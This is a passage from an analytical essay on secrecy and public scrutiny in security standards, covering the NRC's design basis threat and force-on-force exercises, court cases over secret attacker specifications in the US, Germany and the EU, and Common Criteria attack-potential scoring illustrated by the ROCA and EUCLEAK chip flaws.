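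Other changes start sooner. Plants may now write the detailed scenarios, but the NRC chooses the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities from the DBT, and must approve the result. The NRC will also stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and losing one will no longer count as a finding by itself. Without these formal outcomes, the public would no longer learn even the pass rate, and the staff noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format.

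The staff also plans to evaluate an industry-drafted scoring system, modeled on one at the Department of Energy, that would limit how many of the DBT's capabilities attackers can combine in a scenario. NRC staff said the system would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for private guards, and conceded that it might create a perception that exercises don't test the full DBT. That perception would be partly right, because a low limit could make exercises easier without changing the DBT, including its secret numbers.

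The NRC gives several reasons for the overhaul. The security inspection program as a whole would need about half its previous resources, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), and inspectors could concentrate on the most important activities. The staff wrote that labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios, when the purpose was to find and fix weaknesses. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that plants know their own buildings better than the agency does, so involving them would make the scenarios more realistic. He added that the NRC would still choose the target.

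Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argued that letting plant managers run their own tests creates a conflict of interest that violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. The law requires exercises at least every three years that simulate the DBT as fully as practicable. It also requires the NRC to take whatever steps it judges necessary to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

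Groom is right that plant staff could suggest attacks that visitors would miss. But they also know which attacks their guards handle best, and have reason to choose those. The staff's own list of disadvantages included doubts about independence and the perception that plants would be less accountable. Much will depend on who supplies the attackers after 2028 and whether the NRC can reject a scenario that is too easy. The experience at Oak Ridge is a reason to settle both questions before the change.

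### Who would notice a level set too low

A mock attack can expose a blocked gun port or guards who shoot from too far away, but it can't show that the specified attacker is too weak, because the mock attackers have to stay within the specification. By 2006 the commissioners had approved an option to go beyond it, but only for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises and volunteered for a harder one. These harder exercises could show how far beyond the specification a plant can defend itself.

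Congress can change the rules, as it did in 2005 when it made the exercises compulsory and required an annual report, with a classified version if needed. Its committees can also send in auditors. The annual report describes how plants performed against the DBT, so a legislator who wants to know whether the DBT is adequate has to ask separately. Disagreements within the NRC sometimes become public. In January 2009, a staff proposal to add capabilities to the secret specification of the attackers failed on a 2–2 vote of the commissioners, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

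Auditors can find a weapon that disappeared from a draft without explanation, but GAO did not say how many attackers plants should be able to stop. The intelligence and law enforcement officials it consulted had no information that contradicted the NRC's number, though they stressed how little anyone knew about the threat to nuclear plants.

A level that is too low could therefore survive all three kinds of check if the people with clearance prefer it. By the industry's count, plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security by June 2004. A higher level would cost them more and give the NRC more failed exercises to explain, and legislators might have to pay for a federal guard force. Each of them could find a lower estimate of the threat more convincing without acting in bad faith. Neighbors of a plant, who would suffer most from a mistake, usually have no clearance. Cleared reviewers do sometimes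 argue for a higher level. The NRC's staff argued for stronger attackers in 2003 and 2009, and one commissioner wanted a larger vehicle bomb, but they lost on those points.

If the NRC published the explicit criteria that GAO recommended, outsiders could check them without learning the number of attackers. The criteria could state in general terms how the NRC weighs cost, the availability of a weapon and the help that police can provide. The NRC resisted the idea in 2006 on the grounds that criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and did not object that they would help an attacker.

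## Court cases about secret specifications

People who live near a nuclear plant can challenge its license, but they can't read the specification of the attacker it must withstand. Whoever hears the challenge must decide whether the plant's defense is adequate without revealing that specification. In the United States, these disputes usually start before a hearing board inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal appeals court may later review the outcome, but only to decide whether the agency acted lawfully and gave a reasonable explanation.

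### How many are "several persons"?

The citizens' group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace opposed the license for Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. The group's first attempt to contest the plant's security failed. Its proposed expert died in an accident, and after further setbacks a licensing board ruled that the group had "voluntarily defaulted" on the issue. NRC records from February 1980 show that the board then inspected the plant and took evidence behind closed doors without the group.

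An appeal board inside the agency reopened the question. It let the group's lawyers and expert see protected information under a protective order, which required them to sign a promise of secrecy and discuss the material only with authorized people. At first, the order also barred them from publicly discussing protected facts they had learned elsewhere. According to Fitzgerald (1980), in *ALAB-600 (In the Matter of Pacific Gas and Electric)*, the commissioners split evenly over this ban and returned it to the board. The board then decided that it could not stop people from publicly discussing what they had learned outside the hearing, but that they could not use protected information they had seen in the hearing to confirm it.

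The rule at the time required plants to stop an attack by "several persons." The board concluded that it could not test the plan without deciding how many "several" meant, and it set the number in a secret 1981 ruling, ALAB-653. The ruling did not stop the plant, but it required the NRC to be sure of the guards' training before issuing a low-power license. In September 1981, the staff confirmed that they had approved the training plan (NRC, *Guard Training for the Low-Power License*). California's governor, Jerry Brown, asked the commissioners to review the ruling, but they declined.

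The commissioners did agree to reconsider the design basis threat (DBT), and in May 1982 they met behind closed doors to discuss the number of attackers. The NRC later released the transcript, *Briefing on Design Basis Threat* (1982), with about 75 short deletions that removed the number. Staff said at the meeting that the commissioners had chosen a specific number in December 1976. Two months after that decision, senior officials had warned that publishing the number would give attackers extra information, and had recommended classifying it. The commissioners used the word "several" instead.

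Victor Gilinsky, who had been a commissioner in 1976, did not remember fixing a number. The word "several" kept information from attackers, but Gilinsky remembered that officials responsible for reactors had also wanted vague wording so that they would not have to explain why reactors prepared for a weaker attack than fuel factories did.

Keeping the ruling secret caused trouble in other cases. An NRC lawyer told the commissioners that it could not serve as a precedent because only people admitted to the Diablo Canyon case could read it. Many of the agency's staff had not seen it, and another board was using a different number. In the case over Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, a lawyer for the county had read the ruling but the company applying for the license had not. The company's lawyers asked for access to parts of it that summer, according to NRC's *Order (CLI-82-17)* (1982).

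Critics of secrecy call this secret law, meaning rules or interpretations that can decide people's cases but that those people are not allowed to read. At Shoreham, the secrecy put the plant's operator at a disadvantage rather than its opponents.

The exact number of attackers may have mattered more to the lawyers than to the plants' security. Staff who reviewed security plans used a list of criteria and did not need to know the number. Officials thought a slightly higher number would probably not change the criteria. But in a hearing, each extra attacker let a plant's opponents construct more attack scenarios, so they wanted to know the maximum. William Dircks, the agency's executive director, thought it silly to tell intruders how many people the plants could stop. Gilinsky expected a real attacker to study the plant through binoculars rather than look up the regulation.

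The commissioners also heard that a recent law protected numbers for particular sites but not a number that applied to every plant. Commissioner John Ahearne said that Congress had rejected the agency's request to protect the general number and that he expected to have to release it. When the NRC published the transcript that October, it deleted the number anyway, citing exemptions for national security and for information protected by statute.

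Meanwhile, a majority of the commissioners wanted to remove classified material from the ruling and the record behind it. The appeal board's chairman replied that this could not legally be done (Bickwit and Remick, *Diablo Canyon Physical Security*, 1982). The paper included a draft instruction to replace existing copies with edited ones within two days. Staff would also brief everyone who had seen the classified material on their responsibilities, without identifying it. The commissioners published an edited version in July and identified two classified sentences in the original. In October, after no party had objected, they ordered the removal of all classified material, which they called inessential to the ruling (NRC, *Order (CLI-82-30)*, 1982).

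A case over the Catawba plant in South Carolina, though closed to the public, had a more useful public result. Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at the plant and sought exemptions from some anti-theft rules. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League objected, with Edwin Lyman as its expert. In its 2005 decision, LBP-05-10, the licensing board ruled largely for Duke but noted that the public wording about teams of attackers was ambiguous. The board published an edited version of the decision, so commenters who later objected to that wording in the proposed DBT rule could cite the decision.

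### The studies the judges did not see

The 2007 rule grew out of a lawsuit. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued the NRC, arguing that it had changed the DBT without the public procedure the law requires. The NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking, so no court decided whether the groups were right, but the suit brought the public description of the attackers closer to what plants actually had to stop.

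The two groups and the state of New York then challenged the new rule, mainly because it did not require plants to defend against aircraft. The appeals court issued two opinions in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009). Judge Cynthia Hall's majority opinion upheld the rule. She reasoned that guards can fight people who arrive in a truck but would have no attackers to fight after a plane crash. She also accepted the NRC's reliance on other federal agencies and on emergency measures at the plants.

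Hall found nothing in the record to support the charge that cost had influenced the decision. In 2003 a commissioner had considered what plants could afford, but that was for a decision about weapons, not aircraft.

The groups also objected that the NRC had relied on information the public could not see. An agency must usually disclose the facts behind a proposed rule so that people can contest them. All three judges agreed that the NRC had withheld nothing improperly, because Congress had authorized it to keep this kind of information secret. They did not decide whether the secret adversary characteristics documents (ACDs), which the NRC calls guidance, are really rules that it should have opened to public comment.

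Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the issue of aircraft. The NRC had relied on its own secret engineering studies, which it said confirmed that the danger was low, but the studies in the public record suggested otherwise. One, from Argonne National Laboratory, warned of a possible meltdown, and another warned that even a light aircraft could cause one by hitting a control building. The NRC did not mention or rebut these studies in its decision. It also had not offered the judges its own studies for private inspection, even in redacted form, so the judges had to accept "on faith" that those studies supported the NRC.

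The secret studies may have been better evidence than the public ones, some of which dated from 1974 and 1982, long before the NRC ordered plants to prepare for such damage in 2002. But neither the judges nor the groups could compare the two sets. If the NRC had shown the secret studies to the judges alone, the court could at least have checked that the studies reached the stated conclusion, and only a few more people would have known the details.

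### A closed hearing refused

Mothers for Peace also fought a plan to store spent fuel at Diablo Canyon. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, but the NRC had refused on principle to consider the effects of a terrorist attack. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Thomas (2006), writing for the court, rejected this policy. He wrote that secrecy might justify a limited procedure, but not ignoring the subject or refusing to hear the public's views on it.

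NRC staff then examined attacks they considered plausible, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. They estimated that even the worst of these would probably expose the nearest resident to a radiation dose well below 5 rem, the yearly limit for a US nuclear worker. They kept the details of the attacks secret.

The group proposed its own scenario, in which attackers set fire to the fuel and its metal cladding and contaminate a wide area. The staff's estimate was so low that the group suspected the staff had left out such a fire. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the secret analysis. The NRC refused, saying that even under a protective order, the risk of sharing the material outweighed any benefit.

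The group's lawyers challenged the refusal in the appeals court with *Initial Brief for Petitioner* (Curran, Spielberg and Fraser, 2009), and lost. In the 2011 judgment, Thomas accepted that the NRC might have procedures for a closed hearing and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right clearances. But no law required such a hearing, so the agency could decide whether to hold one. The group had not disputed the NRC's legal grounds for withholding the documents.

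The group received an index of the secret documents with the legal ground for withholding each one, and an NRC officer checked whether the list was complete. The staff told the commissioners that they knew about the fire scenario and that it did not change their conclusion. The group could therefore submit evidence but could not find out how the staff had answered it. Its main question, whether the staff had calculated the dose from such a fire, went unanswered.

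### How a German operator lost its license

In Germany, secrecy worked against the operator. In 2003, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store for spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, northwest of Hamburg. A neighbor sued, arguing that the store lacked adequate protection against terrorists. In 2008, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that neighbors have a legal right to such protection and can ask a court to review it. It sent the case back to the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig.

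The authorities withheld documents about the attacks they had assumed and how they had analyzed the effects of those attacks. German law lets them do this when disclosure would harm the state. A special panel of judges can inspect the documents in private, but only to decide whether withholding them is lawful. The judges who decide the main case can't rely on documents that the parties have not seen, because they may base a judgment only on evidence that both sides could comment on.

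The Schleswig court annulled the license in June 2013. It found that the authorities had not adequately investigated and assessed two dangers: a deliberate crash by an Airbus A380, then the largest airliner, and an attack with armor-piercing weapons. It did not find that the store was unsafe. The authorities may have had adequate assessments in their files, but they could not use them in court without showing them to the neighbor. In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal, which made the annulment final. The fuel stayed in the store under an order from the state's nuclear regulator.

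The US and German courts treated gaps in the evidence differently. In the United States, the challengers had to show that the NRC had acted unreasonably, and the judges gave weight to the agency's expertise even where they could not see the studies behind it. In Schleswig, the authorities had to show that their investigation was sufficient, so each document they withheld weakened their case. Under the US approach, an agency loses little by keeping documents secret, while the German approach gives authorities a strong reason to disclose as much as they safely can. But under the German approach, an operator may also lose its license because of gaps in the evidence that it can't fill.

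The German parliament responded in 2021 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The amendment makes explicit that the executive decides which attacks to assume and what protection they require, and it limits how far courts may substitute their own judgment. Neighbors can still sue, but German courts are now closer to the American position, and the authorities have less reason to explain their assumptions.

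### Rules that bind the public

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. He boarded the plane with them anyway and was told to get off. The detailed European Union rules on banned articles were in an unpublished annex to a regulation. Heinrich challenged his treatment before an Austrian tribunal, which asked the European Court of Justice whether an unpublished rule could bind him.

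In case C-345/06, the court ruled in March 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The European Commission had acknowledged in 2004 that the public needed a list of banned articles. In 2008 it replaced the regulation with one that included a published list.

A hijacker can also learn from such a list what he may carry, as one might have from the US limit on knives before September 11. But passengers can't obey a list they can't read, whereas a nuclear operator receives the secret specification it must follow. The court did not require the EU to publish instructions addressed only to airports and screeners.

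This principle does little to help a neighbor of a nuclear plant. The DBT does not require her to do anything, so she can't complain that she doesn't know how to obey it. She wants to know whether it protects her well enough, and an independent reviewer could tell her that without publishing the number. Shoreham's owner had a stronger claim to read the Diablo Canyon ruling, because a board might have judged Shoreham's security plan by the same interpretation.

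### What each procedure protects

Courts and agencies have several ways to handle a secret specification, and they differ in who can test the evidence.

| Procedure | Example | Effect on the hearing | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order and closed hearing | Diablo Canyon appeal | Opponents' lawyers and experts can question the evidence, but can't share it with their clients | Depends on everyone admitted keeping the promise |
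| Inspection by judges alone | Suggested in Thomas's 2009 dissent | Judges can check the agency's claims, but nobody on the other side can point out errors | Adds only a few readers |
| Submissions without access | Diablo Canyon fuel store | Opponents can offer evidence but can't answer the agency's | Adds no readers outside the agency |
| Public summary, index or edited ruling | ALAB-653 after July 1982 | Outsiders can follow part of the reasoning but can't verify the rest | Depends on how many clues remain |

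A closed hearing in which both sides can see the secret evidence preserves more of a fair trial than the other approaches. Lyman has studied nuclear security for years, so he could examine a security argument at Catawba as few judges could. But such experts are scarce, and each side needs one who can get access. The first Diablo Canyon hearing went ahead without the plant's opponents after they lost their expert. A lawyer who can't tell clients what the evidence contains also has trouble getting their instructions, for example on whether to settle.

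A judge inspecting a study alone can easily see whether it reached the conclusion that an agency attributed to it, which was Thomas's concern about the aircraft studies. She is much less likely to notice that the study assumed too small a fire or too slow an attacker. She could appoint a cleared expert to help, but the parties would still have to trust someone they had not chosen.

An edited document can also reveal more than the editor intended. The transcript of the 1982 meeting no longer gives the number of attackers, but it still shows that an early draft study considered between three and twelve, and that the staff would accept as few as five guards dedicated to responding. Together, these figures make a very large number of attackers unlikely.

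A board can reduce the problem of secret law by publishing its legal reasoning with its decision and withholding only the figures and site details. The NRC released an edited version of ALAB-653 about ten months after the ruling, when Shoreham's lawyers were already asking to read it.

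## Common Criteria, where the attacker's score is public

A smart card maker can read a free document that describes the attacker its cards must withstand, whereas the lawyers who argued over "several persons" in the Diablo Canyon and Shoreham cases needed permission to read the number of attackers.

To get a Common Criteria certificate for a computer product, the vendor first writes a "security target," which states what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. An approved laboratory then studies the design and tries to break the product. A certification body, usually a national agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

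Each certificate normally carries an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more design evidence and more testing, including a more demanding search for weaknesses. This search also has its own grade, from VAN.1 to VAN.5 (VAN stands for vulnerability analysis). A plus sign after the EAL means the vendor chose to exceed the level in some respect. Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), which European certifiers use, gives the example of an EAL4+ card tested at VAN.5, the highest grade. A buyer can therefore learn more about the attacker from the VAN grade than from the EAL.

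### How the points add up

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology that laboratories follow, calculates an attack's score, its attack potential, by adding points for five factors.

| Factor | Levels | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day, a week, two weeks, a month | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| | Up to two, three, four, five, six months; longer | 7, 10, 13, 15, 17; 19 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 3, 6, 8 |
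| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 3, 7, 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, easy, moderate, difficult | 0, 1, 4, 10 |
| Equipment | Standard, specialized, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 4, 7, 9 |

Elapsed time covers both finding the weakness and exploiting it. Knowledge is restricted if the vendor shares it under a nondisclosure agreement, sensitive if it stays within particular teams, and critical if only a few individuals have it. An "easy" window means the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten samples. Specialized equipment includes tools that measure a chip's power consumption, while bespoke equipment may have to be custom-built.

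The methodology gives no points for the attacker's motive because, it says, a motive is difficult to turn into a probability of attack. It describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows certifiers to adjust them for different technologies.

The total for the easiest successful attack determines which grades the product can pass. The last column, taken from Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025), gives the assurance levels that require each grade.

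| Total | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to | Highest grade passed | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rating | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic | VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic | VAN.3 | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | VAN.4 | EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High | VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 |

Suppose the easiest attack on a chip takes an expert (6 points) one month (4), with easy access (1) and specialized equipment (4). If the chip's design is public, knowledge of the design adds no points and the total is 15. Attackers with moderate potential can break the chip, so it passes VAN.3 but fails VAN.4. If the attack depends on design documents that the vendor restricts to particular teams, that knowledge adds 7 points and the total is 22. The chip then passes VAN.4, the grade that EAL5 requires, but still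 fails VAN.5.

### Points for keeping the design secret

A year after the vendor gets its EAL5 certificate, an employee posts the design documents online. Although the chip hasn't changed, the attack now scores 15. The chip would fail VAN.4 if a laboratory retested it, but the certificate stays in force until someone reviews it.

The methodology therefore publishes the attacker's score but rewards vendors for keeping details of the product secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cipher designers should not rely on such secrecy. A vendor earns 7 points for keeping the design within particular teams, but only 6 for redesigning the chip so that the attack takes three months instead of one.

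The points reflect real effort, because an attacker must steal the documents or work out their contents from the chip. European rules for smart cards also require an audit of the sites where the vendor keeps such information. The laboratory sees the design, so it looks for weaknesses with more information than most attackers have, then adds points for what an outsider would need to learn. But an audit can only show that the vendor was protecting the documents at the time. A buyer who sees "EAL5" can't tell how much of the rating depends on the documents staying secret.

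### Finding an attack and repeating it

The European rules for smart cards score an attack twice, once for finding it (identification) and once for repeating it on another card (exploitation), because a bank that issues a million cards worries less about the first person who breaks one than about the people who copy him. The scoring tables appear in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) and, for the European Union's own scheme, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

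| Factor | Levels | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour, a day, a week, a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3; 5; 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6; 8; 10 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Cards needed | Under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
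| Equipment | None, standard, specialized, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Not allowed |

There is also a "critical+" level of knowledge, worth 9 points for finding an attack. Open samples are test cards that let the laboratory switch off protections or run its own software, which speeds up the work. The extra points for using one reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get.

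The laboratory adds both columns. A total of 16 to 20 means that the card resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. These totals aren't directly comparable to those in the general methodology, where 25 is enough for the top grade.

The rules assume that the attacker who finds an attack gives complete instructions to the one who repeats it. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack earns no points, because the instructions already contain the key. An attack that uses up too many cards counts as impractical. For a product with 20,000 cards in existence, ENISA sets the limit at 1,025 cards for finding an attack and 248 for repeating it.

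Manufacturers, laboratories and certifiers wrote these rules together but did not publish everything they know. The public document outlines the main kinds of attack, such as cutting into a chip or disturbing its power supply. ENISA refers anyone who wants fuller descriptions or model ratings to the certification bodies. Joint Interpretation Library tells national schemes to give accredited laboratories additional guidance on attack methods, and notes that the state of the art is "not always published." An outsider can therefore check the arithmetic of a rating but not whether the laboratory tried every attack the insiders know about.

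### PSA Certified and its published attacks

GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, published more of this detail for a different certification scheme, PSA Certified, which tests the security core of chips in connected devices. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (December 2025) describes dozens of attacks, scores many of them factor by factor and suggests how a laboratory might test for them. The scoring uses the smart card points without the open-sample factor. A device must resist every attack that scores up to 15 at Level 2, up to 20 at Level 3 and up to 24 at Level 4.

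Several examples involve a "glitch," a brief disturbance of the power, clock or electromagnetic field that makes a chip skip an instruction. A well-timed glitch can make the chip skip the check that its software is genuine.

| Example attack | Finding | Repeating | Total | Levels that must resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue program reads protected memory through a badly configured component | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2, 3, 4 |
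| Glitch exposes a key that all devices share | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Glitch needed on each device | 11 | 9 | 20 | 3, 4 |
| Two glitches needed on each device | 11 | 12 | 23 | 4 |

The second and third attacks are equally hard to find. The 7-point difference comes entirely from repeating them, since a layman can use a shared key, but glitching each device requires skill and equipment.

Any reader can check these scores because they are published, whereas only people with access could check those in a restricted catalogue. The last example mistakenly gives 6 points for repeating the attack in up to a week, when the document's own table gives 4. The correct total is 21, which leaves the attack in the same levels.

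Such a document gives an attacker some help, mainly a list of things to try. But it doesn't tell him when to glitch a particular chip, which GlobalPlatform estimates would take an expert more than a week to work out. Some of the attacks had also appeared in published research. GlobalPlatform still keeps other discussions private. Members of GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts must sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026).

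### What a certificate tells an attacker

An attacker can also learn from a published grade where the laboratory could stop testing. If a successful attack scores within the target level, the product fails. If it scores higher, the laboratory records a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. With the certifier's agreement, the laboratory may skip testing an attack that it expects to score above that level.

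The Swedish certification body, FMV, asks laboratories to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next band up. A laboratory working at VAN.2 would not consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. An attacker with moderate skills and equipment can therefore infer that a product with a VAN.2 certificate may have weaknesses he could exploit that the laboratory did not look for.

Publishing the attack score that a product withstands helps an attacker less than publishing a number of guards would, although advocates of secrecy fear this kind of disclosure. A hacker who knows that a chip resists attacks scoring up to 24 still has to find an attack that scores 25. Renting a better microscope isn't enough, because he also needs to know where the chip is weak. He could learn that from the residual vulnerabilities, but laboratories put those in the technical report, which vendors and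 certifiers normally keep from the public.

Swire's model implies that keeping the grade secret would also give little protection against hackers who can experiment on the product at home. The grade would still matter to buyers because they can't run such tests themselves.

### Two flaws in certified chips

In 2017 and 2024, outside researchers published serious flaws in the cryptographic software that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its security chips.

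The first flaw, ROCA, affected RSA keys. The security of an RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that its owner keeps secret, although their product is public. To generate primes quickly, Infineon's software chose them from numbers with a particular structure. Researchers, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, noticed the structure by studying many keys the chips had produced. They showed how to calculate a private key from the public one, without access to the card. For a common key length of 2,048 bits, they estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing.

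The second flaw affected ECDSA, a method of signing messages. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described an attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for signing in to websites. According to slides from a talk by Roche, the time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with the secret number. The chip disguised the number by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was only 32 bits long, and the timing revealed enough to undo it. An attacker could measure the timing from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

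| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2017 | 2024 |
| Certification | Products up to EAL5+ | VAN.4 for computer security modules, VAN.5 for other chips |
| Time undetected | At least five years | 14 years |
| What an attacker needs | The public key and computing time | The device itself and specialist equipment |
| Main consequence | Estonia suspended the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards | Attackers could copy a YubiKey's signing keys |

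The EUCLEAK paper counts about 80 evaluations of the affected chips and software between 2010 and 2024, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024). The side-channel flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7.0, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024). Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's software with its own, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that the flaw can't be fixed in the affected devices but is unlikely to be exploited, because an attacker would need physical possession of the device and about €11,000 of equipment.

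The laboratories missed EUCLEAK even though published guidance warned about this type of attack. Under the current methodology, evaluators are to consider leaks through timing and electromagnetic emissions, and the smart card rules describe these leaks at length. It is less clear whether the guidance covered ROCA. The 2022 methodology excludes weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from the vulnerability analysis, and laboratories check only that the vendor implemented the algorithm correctly. If similar rules applied when laboratories evaluated the ROCA chips, the chips' unusual way of choosing primes may have escaped both the analysis and the implementation check.

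### Access to products and access to scores

Neither discovery depended on the public scoring tables. The ROCA researchers needed keys from real cards. For EUCLEAK, NinjaLab, the security company Roche co-founded, needed a card on which it could run its own programs. It found one for sale, the Feitian A22, with a chip similar to the YubiKey's. The company used the card to learn how Infineon's software worked, then attacked a YubiKey.

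The public record of certificates may have helped a little. Roche cites the Feitian card's certification report, which gives its level as EAL5+ in 2018. ENISA now asks vendors to consider such "sibling products," which share features with a certified chip but have fewer protections. If attackers could buy one but nobody had publicly identified it as a substitute, the laboratory adds only 2 points for it.

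The public tables became more useful once Roche had published the attack, because outsiders could then use them to judge whether the chip had deserved its grade. In a rough calculation under the current rules, finding the attack scores 15 points if it took one expert (5) more than a month (5), with specialized equipment (3), a sibling product (2) and public information. Repeating it adds 12 if that takes an expert (4) less than a week (4) with similar equipment (4). The total is 27, and a card needs 31 for VAN.5, so the chip should have failed.

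Other assumptions change the result. Treating the equipment as standard would lower the total to 23, and €11,000 is close to the €10,000 limit that ENISA sets for a single piece of standard equipment. A vendor might argue that the attack needs experts in both cryptography and side channels, which would add 2 points in each phase and bring the total to exactly 31, so the chip would pass. ENISA allows the "multiple expert" level only in very specific cases, so the lower totals are more plausible.

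If the scoring method had been secret, the researchers would still have found both flaws, but outsiders could not have made this comparison. Publishing the design might have exposed the flaws sooner, since a cryptographer could have read how the chip chose its primes, which no one could learn from the score alone.

This evidence is hard to apply to a guarded site. Researchers can legally buy a card and attack it, but outsiders cannot test a nuclear plant's guards. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the number of attackers a plant must withstand, outsiders could argue about whether it was high enough, but they would not gain the kind of access that let researchers find ROCA and EUCLEAK.

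### Working to the score

ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip at VAN.5, while criminals can work on the same chip for years. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, complained that the real world was two steps ahead of Common Criteria. He also pointed out that a vendor doesn't have to fix a flaw if the attack scores above the target grade, which leaves the customer with a flaw that the laboratory knows about.

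A public threshold makes this easier to exploit. The glitch that scores 20 in GlobalPlatform's example is just within PSA Certified's Level 3. A designer can put it out of scope by making it slightly harder to repeat, so that it takes two days instead of one and scores 21. The device is then a little safer, but the designer has no reason to do more.

Vendors also have some influence over the result. The sponsor of an evaluation, often the vendor, chooses and usually pays the laboratory. The vendor may challenge the points the laboratory gives an attack, and the certification body settles any disagreement.

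Supporters of the system can answer part of this. Laboratories may estimate the score of an attack they had no time to finish if measurements support the estimate. European guidance encourages them to look for new attacks instead of working through a list. GlobalPlatform requires a test of any attack that seems to score just above the limit, so a designer can't rely on an optimistic estimate. Secrecy would not remove the problem, because vendors have to know the threshold to design for it, just as nuclear guards have to know theirs.

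### Tables that go out of date

An oscilloscope that only a specialist could afford ten years ago may now be cheap. ENISA classes equipment as standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000 and bespoke above that, and acknowledges that it will have to revise the list as tools become cheaper and easier to get. Published attacks can also lower a chip's score, even if the chip hasn't changed, because laboratories stop awarding points for the time and skill it took to develop a new technique once certifiers decide that it is mature. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the consultancy NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK for a client.

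The tables also fit some products badly. O'Donoghue notes that the smart card method concentrates on physical attacks, while connected devices mostly face remote ones. He describes an attack on the protected part of a phone's processor that combined four software flaws. If an expert with standard equipment needed a week to find each flaw, each would score 8 points alone. Together they would take about a month and score only 9, because the expert and the equipment count once and the extra weeks add one point. A defense therefore earns little for forcing an attacker to find four flaws instead of one. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new topic for the time factor, since they could shorten the search for such flaws.

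The main reply is to update the documents regularly. The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, is the first cybersecurity certification scheme the Union has adopted (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). ENISA has revised its smart card document several times since 2022. National representatives endorsed version 2 in March 2025, but it could become binding only after the European Commission added it to the scheme's regulation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) sets out separate rules for larger equipment.

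Updates take work and can lag behind attackers. Drawing on his experience at a testing laboratory, Boswell (2012) explained in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* that a new attack usually has to become practical and repeatable before certifiers can agree on a rating. Until then, they can do little except follow the research. Laboratories also have to fit a growing list of attacks into a limited evaluation. Publication at least lets outsiders see which version of the table a laboratory used and argue that a price or a time is out of date.

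### What buyers read into a certificate

A certificate covers only a particular version of a product, used under the conditions in its security target, against attacks up to a stated score. Roche observes that people nevertheless often consider chips with high certificates "inviolable." Boswell quotes the standard's warning that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can make an evaluation meaningless.

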